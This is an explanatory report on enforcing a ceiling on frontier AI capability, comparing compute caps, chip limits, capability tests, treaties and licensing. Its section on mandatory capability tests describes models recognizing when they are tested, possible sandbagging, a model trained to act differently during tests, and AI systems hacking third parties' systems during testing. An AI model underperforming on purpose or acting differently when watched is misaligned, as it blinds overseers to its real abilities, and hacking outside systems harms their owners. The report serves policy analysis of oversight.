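# Enforcing a Ceiling on Frontier AI Capability

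## What a capability ceiling is and what enforcing it requires

A capability ceiling is a rule that no one may build an AI system above a stated level of ability, such as that of a skilled professional or of the best human experts. Companies can still build and sell AI below the ceiling, and researchers can still work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend. Supporters of a ceiling want to gain time, because they fear that AI much more capable than people could escape human control, and they doubt that anyone will learn how to prevent this before companies build such systems.

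Published proposals put the ceiling in different places. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) drafts a treaty that bans AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody knows where that point lies, the treaty would halt development much earlier, before AI can automate AI research. A ceiling can also move. In *Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's scenario built around a US–China deal, the two governments raise the ceiling in step and then, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), hold it for about ten years at the level of top human geniuses.

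### Ceiling, pause, slowdown and safety standard

A pause stops all progress at the frontier, including progress that would stay well below any dangerous level. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple version in which companies must, for a time, use all their computing power to run existing models for customers, which leaves none for improving them. A slowdown allows the same systems to be developed, but later. The paper's version would reserve perhaps 70% of a company's computing power for outside customers and 25% for safety work done in the open, leaving 5% for everything else.

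A safety standard does not limit an AI system's capability. Lifland and colleagues give the example of a rule that no company may run more than a 1% existential risk (a risk of human extinction or some equally permanent disaster) per month, as judged by outside assessors. A company may build a superhuman system if it meets that standard. They also propose a cap on the models that companies may use to automate AI research, but this cap limits only use. A company could train a stronger model but would have to wait, perhaps nine months, before using it for research.

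A capability ceiling differs from both a pause and a safety standard. It allows a developer to train a better coding model that stays under the limit, which a pause would forbid. Unlike a safety standard, it forbids a superhuman system until the parties agree to raise the limit, even if the developer has strong evidence that the system would be safe.

Real proposals mix the types. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted is partly a pause, since it also bans research that would make general models more capable, and it would end once alignment research had a multi-year record of success. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* warns against picturing restraint as one long pause after which the race resumes unchanged. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, prefers a gate at each new level of ability, with a workable procedure for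 passing it. A ceiling with such a gate acts as a flat prohibition most of the time and as a safety standard whenever the parties consider raising it.

People disagree about which of these policies to choose. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development both infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits are great and safe construction is possible. Amodei, who heads Anthropic, wants to slow down instead, and the company has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, as StanislavKrym (2026) reports in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Lifland (2026) replied a day later in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, arguing that making the risk very small will take many years, that the US lead over China is much shorter than that, and that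 the US should therefore pause at once and try to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei's three objections also apply to a ceiling. The one about authoritarian states is an objection about enforcement, since a ceiling that binds only those willing to obey it would give everyone else the lead.

### Training, inference and the units of compute

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. A training run is the computation that sets them. The software has the model predict something, such as the next word of a text, measures the error, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips.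 Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems, and uses less computation but much more human labor.

Running a finished model is called inference. The weights stay fixed, and each answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation that training took. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but the result is a file that anyone who holds it can copy. Scher and colleagues therefore want to stop a dangerous system before its training run. After that, the authorities would also have to police inference everywhere someone might run the model.

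It has become harder to tell whether a model falls below a capability ceiling. The *International AI Safety Report* finds that since the start of 2025, gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when a model is used. Reasoning systems, which work through a problem in written steps before answering, tend to do better when they work for longer. So the same weights might fall below the ceiling when the model answers immediately and above it when the model runs for hours with tools.

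Rules on AI computation use two easily confused units. A FLOP (floating-point operation) is a single step of arithmetic, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. The largest runs of 2025 probably passed 10^26 FLOP, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. An H100-equivalent is a unit of speed, equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Scher and colleagues set it at 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* compares chips by their peak speed on 8-bit numbers, so the two methods can give different H100-equivalents for some chips.

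The two units connect through a short formula:

$$C = N \times R \times u \times t$$

Here $C$ is training compute, $N$ is the number of H100-equivalents, $R$ is the peak speed of one of them, $u$ is the fraction of that speed the run achieves, and $t$ is the time in seconds. If $u$ is 0.4, a run on 100,000 H100-equivalents reaches 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days, and a run on 10,000 takes nearly ten months. Someone with fewer chips can therefore reach the same total by training for longer, at least up to a point.

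A model's capability depends on its algorithms and training data as well as on compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the FLOP needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, and that the transformer (the network design behind most current models) cut it by a factor of 7.2. Developers can also get good training data from a stronger model by training on its outputs, which is called distillation. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples, although the method requires an existing stronger model and so cannot directly advance the frontier. A limit on FLOP therefore holds capability constant only if algorithms and data do not improve, which is why Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as training.

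### Five conditions for a ceiling to hold

The argument that a ceiling can work comes down to five conditions:

1. The parties can state the line and measure whether a system lies above it.
2. Crossing the line takes something that governments can control.
3. Someone finds a violation before breakout, the point at which the violator has a system above the line.
4. The response is credible, meaning that it would stop the violator and that would-be violators expect it.
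5. The first four stay true for as long as the world needs the ceiling.

If all five hold, anyone who tries to cross the ceiling gets caught and stopped in time, and most will not try. If one fails, the others don't help much. For example, even perfect inspections are of little use if nobody is prepared to act on what the inspectors find.

Condition 1 is hard to meet because a measurement taken after training may come too late. Scher and colleagues point out that the field has no reliable way to predict when a model will acquire dangerous abilities, so a developer could exceed the ceiling by accident. "Human level" is also vague, because models already beat most people at some tasks and fail at others that people find easy. Proposals therefore tend to set a legal limit on a proxy, usually training FLOP, which works only to the extent that it tracks ability.

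For condition 2, compute is the obvious candidate. Carlsmith notes that the supply of advanced chips depends on a handful of companies, such as ASML, which makes the machines that print them, and TSMC, which manufactures them, and that large data centers need conspicuous amounts of power. On algorithms, Carlsmith thinks that one country would struggle to verify what another's researchers are working on, and that the surveillance needed to be sure would itself be frightening. Scher and colleagues are more hopeful, because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, and inspectors could interview them and protect whistleblowers. That argument seems fair for companies but weaker for a state that has ordered its own researchers to keep quiet.

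Condition 3 requires that the time to detect a violation plus the time to respond be less than the breakout time, which runs from the start of the violation to a system above the ceiling. Detection depends on verification, the ways one party checks that another is keeping a rule. Verification covers both completeness (the parties have declared every relevant chip) and correctness (the declared chips are doing what their owners say). The design of a deal also changes the breakout time. Scher and colleagues would leave existing chips running in monitored data centers so that people can keep using today's AI, but they acknowledge that a country that expelled the inspectors would have its hardware ready. Decommissioning the chips and the supply chain might extend the breakout time to a decade or more.

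Detecting a violation does not stop it, and some violators will not try to hide. Under condition 4, Scher and colleagues begin with diplomacy and sanctions but leave room for states to disrupt a project directly. Carlsmith expects that the threat of cyber or physical attack may have to back any cooperative deal, and raises the idea of putting approved data centers where rivals could strike them. Carrying out such a threat against a great power could start a war, but the threat will not deter violations unless it is believed.

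Condition 5 is easy to underrate because small risks compound. A regime with a 5% chance of failing each year has about a 60% chance of lasting ten years and a 36% chance of lasting twenty. Researchers disagree about how long it must last. Scher and colleagues want the world to prepare for decades. Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition controlling compute could be reasonably confident that a pause would hold for at least a few years, perhaps much longer, but he thinks the difficulty of restraining algorithmic research might rule out pauses of several decades.

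### Who could cross a ceiling in December 2026

The developers closest to any plausible ceiling are a few US companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* treats OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as the five with the most resources, and estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic probably more than 1 million. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their compute from cloud companies, as Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* explains. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own over 70% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. A US regulator could therefore reach most of the frontier through the few companies that own the hardware.

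The next developers a ceiling must cover are Chinese. Amodei, as quoted by StanislavKrym, estimates that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models and rarely more than a few months apart from each other. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the US paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries stopped, the next actor would likely need a couple of years. As training costs fall, the ceiling will have to cover more developers.

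States could also break the ceiling. The US and Chinese governments can each commandeer the chips, staff and weights of the companies on their territory, and either could run a covert program to train AI above the ceiling. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that large secret state facilities probably did not exist yet, but that this could change once governments saw what was at stake. Conditions 3 and 4 are much harder to meet against a state than against a company, because a company that cheats faces its own government's courts and police, while a state faces only other states. Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic about governments enforcing the ceiling on companies.

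Each proposed mechanism of enforcement addresses some of the five conditions:

| Mechanism | What it is meant to do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cap | Replace "ability" with a number that inspectors can count, and limit it | 1, 2 |
| Capability test | Measure whether a model lies above the line | 1 |
| License | Make training or release depend on permission that a regulator can withdraw | 2, 4 |
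| Chip tracking | Show where the chips are and expose missing ones | 2, 3 |
| Checks on declared data centers | Show what the known chips are doing | 3 |
| Treaty | Bind rival states to one line, with agreed penalties and reasons to stay in | 4, 5 |
| Threat of sabotage or force | Stop a violator whom law and sanctions do not stop | 4 |
| Single international project | Put frontier chips and researchers under joint control and remove the motive to race | 2, 3, 5 |

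## Caps on training compute

A compute cap limits ability indirectly, by forbidding anyone to train a model with more than a stated number of FLOP. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would prefer to limit ability itself, but a measurement of ability can come too late. According to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, it may be impossible to contain a dangerous system once it exists. Aguirre adds in Chapter 8 of *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that a company that has spent heavily on a system will be under enormous pressure to use it, and that someone may leak or steal the system.

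Developers can work out compute in advance. A standard approximation for language models is

$$C \approx 6 \times P \times D$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and its developer knows this before renting a single chip. Outsiders can check the figure afterwards, partly because cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, as the law-journal article *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out.

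Large runs also need hardware that is hard to get. Aguirre compares large amounts of compute to enriched uranium, which is scarce, expensive and difficult to make. MIRI puts the cost of a 10^24 FLOP run at around a million dollars, so even a low cap would not affect hobbyists. A cap also doesn't require anyone to identify the danger first. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, prefer compute limits to capability tests mainly for this reason, since the tests miss failures nobody has thought of.

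A cap on training compute is useful only if compute tracks ability. The main evidence that it does comes from scaling laws, which are measured relationships between training compute and a model's prediction error. The error falls smoothly as compute rises, but practical abilities improve less regularly. While OpenAI was developing GPT-3, its models scored close to zero on a test of arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when performance jumped.

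### Four proposals and two laws

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four proposals for an international agreement that specify a numerical limit on training compute. Scher and colleagues propose the lowest limit. Aguirre and *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) both propose the highest, 10^27 FLOP.

| Proposal or law | Ban on training above | Oversight or duties from | Limit on processing speed |
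|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP (approval and monitoring) | Monitoring of clusters above 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None stated | None stated |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP (license) | Ban above 10^19 FLOP/s, license from 10^17 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP (license) | Ban above 10^20 FLOP/s, license from 10^18 |
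| EU AI Act | No ban | 10^25 FLOP | None |
| California's SB 53 | No ban | 10^26 FLOP | None |

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a less strict limit than their entry implies. They mention 10^25 only as an example of an initial ceiling, and crossing it would trigger closer scrutiny.

The lowest and highest bans differ a thousandfold, mostly because they have different purposes. Aguirre wants the cap to prevent a runaway to superintelligence, and set it above the compute used to train any AI system by early 2025. He concedes that a compute limit is a blunt tool and that, unless it is quite low, it probably won't prevent human-level AI powerful enough to disrupt society. He relies on legal liability and licensing for that.

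Scher and colleagues rely much more heavily on the cap, so they set it below models that already exist. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and they count between 50 and 100 existing models above their limit. MIRI calls the figure a gamble but gives two main reasons for going so low. First, nobody knows how many FLOP a dangerous system needs, so it is safer to set the limit low. Second, the treaty would take a year or two to come into force, and by then the same number of FLOP will produce a more capable model than it does now.

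A cap of 10^27 FLOP looks far too high to hold AI at roughly human level. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that a person's lifetime learning takes about 10^24 FLOP. If that estimate is right, a training method as efficient as the brain could reach human level without exceeding any of the four caps. A cap can therefore keep AI below human level only while training methods remain much less efficient than the brain, as they are today.

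The EU AI Act and SB 53 set similar compute thresholds, but neither law caps training compute. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and SB 53 uses 10^26 FLOP to define a frontier model. A developer that crosses either threshold takes on extra duties but can keep training. A government that wanted a cap could reuse these laws' definitions and rules for counting compute, but it would have to add a ban on training above the threshold.

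### From FLOP to chips

Scher and colleagues pair their FLOP limits with a limit on hardware. Any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must sit in a declared facility. To see why they chose 16, suppose that someone trains on 16 H100s in secret and achieves 40% of their peak speed:

$$16 \times 989 \times 10^{12} \times 0.4 \approx 6.3 \times 10^{15} \text{ FLOP per second}$$

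At that rate, a run takes about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring would begin, and about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, where the ban would begin. A small undeclared cluster can break the monitoring rule fairly easily but would have to run for years to break the ban.

Five years is a high estimate. H100s run about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on the 16-bit numbers assumed here. Scher and colleagues calculate that with 8-bit training at 50% of peak speed, the same cluster would need 7.3 days and two years to reach the two thresholds. MIRI notes that a two-year run would be unprecedented and that someone might detect it.

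The calculation also shows how the two limits depend on each other. Without the chip limit, inspectors would have no way to count FLOP in buildings they don't know about. The FLOP limit in turn determines how large an undeclared cluster the inspectors can afford to miss. With 16-bit numbers and 40% of peak speed again, the times are:

| Undeclared H100s | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
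|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 5,000 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 80 years |
| 16,000 | 2 days | 5 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 10 months |

With a cap of 10^27 FLOP, inspectors could overlook a cluster of 16,000 chips and still have five years to find it before it exceeds the cap. To have the same margin with a cap of 10^24 FLOP, they would have to find clusters of 16 chips, which MIRI admits probably nobody can do reliably. Higher caps are therefore easier to enforce, but they allow more capable systems.

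### Limits on processing speed

Aguirre and Miotti et al. would also limit computing speed, measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Running at peak speed, about 100 H100 chips reach 10^17 FLOP/s, and about 100,000 reach 10^20.

A speed limit on training clusters lengthens the breakout time. A cluster running constantly at 10^19 FLOP/s would need more than three years to reach 10^27 FLOP, which gives other governments time to react even if the developer has decided to break the cap.

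Aguirre's speed limit applies to finished models when they run. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* define this speed as the compute that goes into the next output, divided by the time between outputs. The count includes every computation that could have changed the output, so a developer could not escape the limit by splitting a problem among copies of a model that share their work.

The idea of slowing AI to human speed appeared earlier in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018), which proposes limiting hardware to prevent "speed superintelligence", an AI that thinks as people do but much faster. The paper cites an estimate that the brain performs at most 10^17 operations per second, the speed at which Miotti and colleagues would start licensing. But the brain is a poor guide for setting a limit, because thirty years at that speed comes to almost 10^26 operations,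 about a hundred times Forethought's figure for a lifetime of learning.

### Where compute and ability come apart

The AI company Cohere argues in *The Limits of Thresholds* that compute equals neither capability nor risk. For a capability ceiling, the most serious version of this objection concerns post-training. Estimates of training compute usually cover only the final pre-training run and leave out post-training, including reinforcement learning (training by reward). According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, current post-training methods can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 30 would. At the top of that range, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would perform like one trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

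Counting training compute more completely helps somewhat. The EU AI Act includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data in its total. When a developer distills a larger model into a smaller one, Aguirre would also count the compute used to make the larger model. These rules stop developers from leaving post-training out of the total, but a FLOP of post-training can still add far more ability than a FLOP of pre-training. Regulators could leave a margin for this by setting the cap lower, perhaps by a factor of 30, but that would ban many more harmless models.

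Existing models are a further problem. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using them and add up to 10^23 FLOP of post-training, since many have weights that anyone can download. The most capable model allowed would then be the best one available when the treaty began, improved by that extra training. It could be much more capable than anything a developer could train from scratch under the 10^24 FLOP cap.

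A training cap also doesn't limit the compute a model uses when it runs. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that reasoning models would undermine laws based on the scale of pre-training, including the EU's 10^25 threshold. A user can get better answers by letting a model reason for longer, or by asking it the same question many times and keeping the best answer. Scher and colleagues' definition of frontier training methods leaves out such techniques, and they acknowledge that reasoning models may be an early sign that their plan depends too heavily on how AI is currently built.

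Aguirre's proposal covers run-time compute, because his 10^27 FLOP cap applies to all the compute that goes into an output, including training. But a model trained with 10^26 FLOP could still use another 9 × 10^26 on one answer. At the maximum speed he would allow, that is about 100,000 H100s working on a single question for more than three months. It is hard to be confident that such a system would stay below human level.

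Some models use a lot of compute but aren't dangerous. A self-driving system or a medical model might need more than 10^24 FLOP and still be useless for planning or AI research. Scher and colleagues would let the treaty's technical body grant exceptions for such models, subject to a veto by the US or China. This seems sensible, but it requires someone to judge whether a model is narrow, and a compute cap was supposed to avoid such judgments.

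Narrow models can also be dangerous with very little compute. Researchers who repurposed MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, to look for toxic molecules found tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. A cap on general-purpose training is unlikely to prevent this. The 2023 US executive order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold.

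### A filter or a ceiling

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of these objections. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends treating a threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". On this view, the threshold only has to identify models that deserve a closer look, and regulators can then examine what each one can do. Mistakes have fairly minor consequences. If the EU's threshold catches a harmless model, the developer has to do some extra testing and reporting, and if it misses a dangerous one, the European Commission can designate that model individually.

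This defends the EU's threshold well, but it is a much weaker defense of a cap that is itself the ceiling. Under a ban, nobody takes the closer look. Harmless models above the line never get built, and dangerous ones below it are legal, perhaps without any inspector having seen them. The cap must be low enough to stop every system above the ceiling but high enough to allow useful AI, and there may be no such number.

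Scher and colleagues' design uses compute as a filter for closer scrutiny, but only between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. In that range, developers would need approval before training, inspectors would check that they used only permitted methods, and the technical body could examine the model during training and order a pause. The design applies no scrutiny below 10^22 FLOP and bans training above 10^24, with a few exceptions.

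Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that regulators run a broad set of capability tests and adjust the cap if a model reaches a given score with less compute than earlier models needed. They want a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise. Another reason for a margin is that regulators would learn a cap was too high only by testing a model that someone had already trained legally.

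## Mandatory capability tests

A mandatory capability test measures what a model can do rather than how much compute went into it. The law requires a developer to submit a model for testing, and the result determines whether the developer may continue to train, use or sell it. Companies and governments already run many capability tests, mostly for their own information. Such tests can enforce a ceiling only if someone has decided in advance what happens to a model that scores too high, and has the power to carry out that decision.

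Tests have a clear advantage over compute caps because they measure capability, which is what the ceiling limits. A good test would detect a gain in capability whether it came from a better algorithm, distillation or longer reasoning. It would also detect abilities that nobody set out to build. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, sees skill at cyberattacks increasingly emerging as a by-product of general gains in programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

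A fixed ceiling would make the testers' work easier. They now have to keep inventing harder tests as models improve, but under a ceiling they could spend years refining tests for a single capability threshold.

### From tasks to a decision

The procedure has four steps:

1. The regulator chooses tasks that stand for the forbidden abilities, such as breaking into a well-defended network or carrying out an AI research project.
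2. Testers draw out the model's best performance by giving it tools, time, good instructions and sometimes extra training. Researchers call this elicitation.
3. The testers compare the best result with the line.
4. The regulator orders the developer to stop, restricts how the developer may use the model, or lets the work continue.

Step 1 requires judgment that no inspector can supply. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that even perfect proof that a model scores below a threshold doesn't show whether the threshold addresses the risk.

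Step 2 makes the results lopsided. Leaving luck aside,

$$\hat{A} = \max_{e \in E} S(e) \le A$$

where $A$ is the most the model can do, $S(e)$ is its score under elicitation method $e$, and $E$ is the set of methods the testers try. A high score proves that the model has the ability. A low score proves only that none of those methods brought it out. A careful regulator would therefore let training continue only if

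$$\hat{A} + m_1 + m_2 < L$$

where $L$ is the line, $m_1$ allows for ability that the testers failed to draw out, and $m_2$ allows for growth before the next test. If the margins are too small, a model slips over the ceiling. If they are too large, the real limit sits far below the one the parties agreed to.

### When to test

A regulator can require tests during training, before the developer uses the model internally, or before public release. A release test can keep a dangerous model from the public, but the developer's staff can still use it for AI research and a spy can still steal it. A test before internal use would prevent the research but not the theft. Only a test during training can stop a model above the ceiling from existing, and only if the developer halts the run while the model still scores below the ceiling.

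In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber ability in its safety framework. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. OpenAI responded by scaling up its tests of safeguards and security controls. That may have been a reasonable way to handle a finished model, but it did not keep AI capability below a ceiling.

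Testing during training is feasible because developers can save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, as a run goes on. The delay need not be long. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra in four days. But an unfinished model has not yet been post-trained, so testers would have to post-train a copy of each checkpoint to learn what the finished model could do, which would take longer.

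The tests also carry some danger. Taylor (2026) notes in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each hacked into third parties' systems during testing. A regulator that demands earlier and more thorough tests needs secure places to run them.

### Getting a model's best performance

Enforcement by testing first assumes that a test shows the most a model can do. Chance alone makes this doubtful. A model that succeeds at a task 10% of the time will fail ten attempts in a row about 35% of the time. Testers would need 29 straight failures to be 95% confident that the success rate is below 10%, and an attacker who can keep trying may need only one success.

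Results also depend on how many tokens testers use and which version of the model they test. One of the AI Security Institute's simulated company networks, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps to compromise, and the institute reports progress against the number of tokens used, up to 100 million. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. A later checkpoint of the same model did so in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. That difference could be chance, but the later checkpoint also completed an industrial-control simulation that no earlier model had completed.

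Good elicitation also does not carry over reliably from one model to the next. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found in *EvalDetectBench* that prompts chosen because they drew out one model's ability to tell tests from real use could perform near chance on others. That ability is itself a problem for testers. The researchers showed 12 models transcripts of both tests and real use and asked them to tell the two apart. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores ran from 0.76 to 0.89, and each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones.

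A model that recognizes a test could deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Li and colleagues name this risk but do not measure it. The evidence on whether recognition changes behavior is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did, and another that found recognizing a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognize the evaluation.

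Most of this research concerns how well models behave. Capability tests are somewhat more reliable, because the score is still good evidence if a model knows it is being tested but tries its best anyway. Hua and colleagues also found a partial remedy. They trained a model to act differently during tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved as it did with real users. Testers can do this only if the developer gives them access to the model's internals, so a mandatory regime should probably require that access.

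The developer's motives may be a bigger problem than the model's. Under a ceiling, a company that has spent billions of dollars on a training run profits from a low score, and it can get one by making little effort to elicit the model's full capabilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) observes that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests by the companies or by assessors they have chosen. An enforcement regime would need testers who are not chosen or paid by the developer.

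### Stopping in time

The second premise is that capability rises slowly enough for a regulator to see models approaching the limit. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports a case where it did not. Zero Energy is the institute's hardest simulated company network and, unlike earlier ones, contains no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt to break into it. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12.

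The institute had spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and its chief executive wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Constantin reports that the median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) stresses that the model's safeguards were off, that no security team was defending the network, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. These caveats are good reasons not to assume that members of the public could use the model to break into a real company, but they do much less to explain why one generation of models always failed and the next always succeeded.

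A single pass-or-fail test can exaggerate a jump, though. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes a dispute over whether sudden new abilities are real or come from all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for near misses. The security company Irregular put the same two models through tests with several levels of difficulty, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* shows a large but less abrupt gain:

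| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy, finished runs | 0% | 100% |
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench, full attacks | 27% | 59% |

The difficulty labels are rough, since GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones. But a regulator with these results would have known that the older model could already do some of the work, whereas one relying on Zero Energy alone would have had no warning.

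The margin for growth, $m_2$, also depends on a forecast, and recent forecasts have been too low. The AI Security Institute measures a model's cyber ability by the length of the tasks it can complete reliably, counted in the time human experts need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every 8 months, and in February 2026 it cut the figure to 4.7 months, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports. A regulator testing every six months would allow for growth by a factor of 1.7 under the older estimate and 2.4 under the newer one. Later models have exceeded even the newer trend.

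Even these figures may understate the problem, because they track the best models over time. Within a single training run, a model can go from no capability to surpassing the previous best models in a few months. Tests during training should therefore take place at fixed increases in compute rather than on fixed dates, and they should include tasks well below the capability ceiling as well as at it. With those precautions, a regulator might stop a run before the model exceeds the ceiling, but it has little chance of doing so if models are tested only once per release.

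### Models the tester never sees

The third premise is that the testers have the real model. For declared computing, Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors verify that the developer trained the model as claimed and that the test results are genuine. Otherwise the developer could hand over a weaker checkpoint and run the stronger one elsewhere. Inspectors must also rule out undeclared computing.

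Baker and colleagues think states could eventually verify all of this for projects that use thousands of chips for months, but many of the tools they describe do not exist yet or have not been seriously tried. A company that wants to sell its model must eventually show it to someone, but a state running a covert program can avoid submitting its model for testing, and better tests cannot help in that case.

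### Tests and compute caps together

Tests and compute caps have different weaknesses, so several proposals combine them, using compute to decide which training runs to test. Lifland and colleagues want the US government to measure frontier capability with a combined score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, preferably including some private tests that companies cannot prepare for. Outside testers would have access to the companies' internal models, and regulators would use the results to tighten or loosen limits on how companies use their compute.

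Combining capability tests with a compute cap seems better than using either measure alone. Tests can show that the cap has become too high, and the cap still limits a model whose abilities the testers have missed. But testers would never see a model trained efficiently enough to stay under the compute threshold for testing, so that threshold has to fall as training methods improve.

### What governments can demand

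In the United States, federal testing is voluntary. *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which President Trump signed in June, has the National Security Agency run classified tests to identify "covered frontier models". According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), the order expressly disclaims any power to license models or clear them in advance. BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that the final text shortened the government's review window before release from 90 days to 30. The administration finished a framework for testing models' hacking ability in August but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

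The Commerce Department's testing center has voluntary agreements with major developers to check models for cyber, biological and chemical risks before release. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Six companies have also promised the White House to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). A bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would set up an evaluation program in the Department of Energy, and Hawley says the bill would make reporting and monitoring mandatory, according to the law firm King & Spalding.

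The UK has a stronger testing body but no more power to compel testing. Its AI Security Institute has studied more than 30 frontier systems since 2023, but it is a research organization, not a regulator, and companies give it access by agreement.

The European Union can demand more under its AI Act, which requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to test them, including by trying to provoke harmful behavior. The European Commission's AI Office can also evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and can request access to the model and its source code. If it finds a serious risk, the Commission can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under the Act's timetable, it has been able since August 2026 to fine developers who refuse. However, these powers mainly concern models on the European market, and the Act sets no test score at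 which a developer must stop training.

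## Licenses for training and releasing frontier models

A license is permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids. If governments licensed frontier AI, training or releasing a powerful model would be illegal unless a regulator approved that particular model. The regulator could base its decisions on a compute cap or a capability test, and the licensing requirement would let it enforce those decisions.

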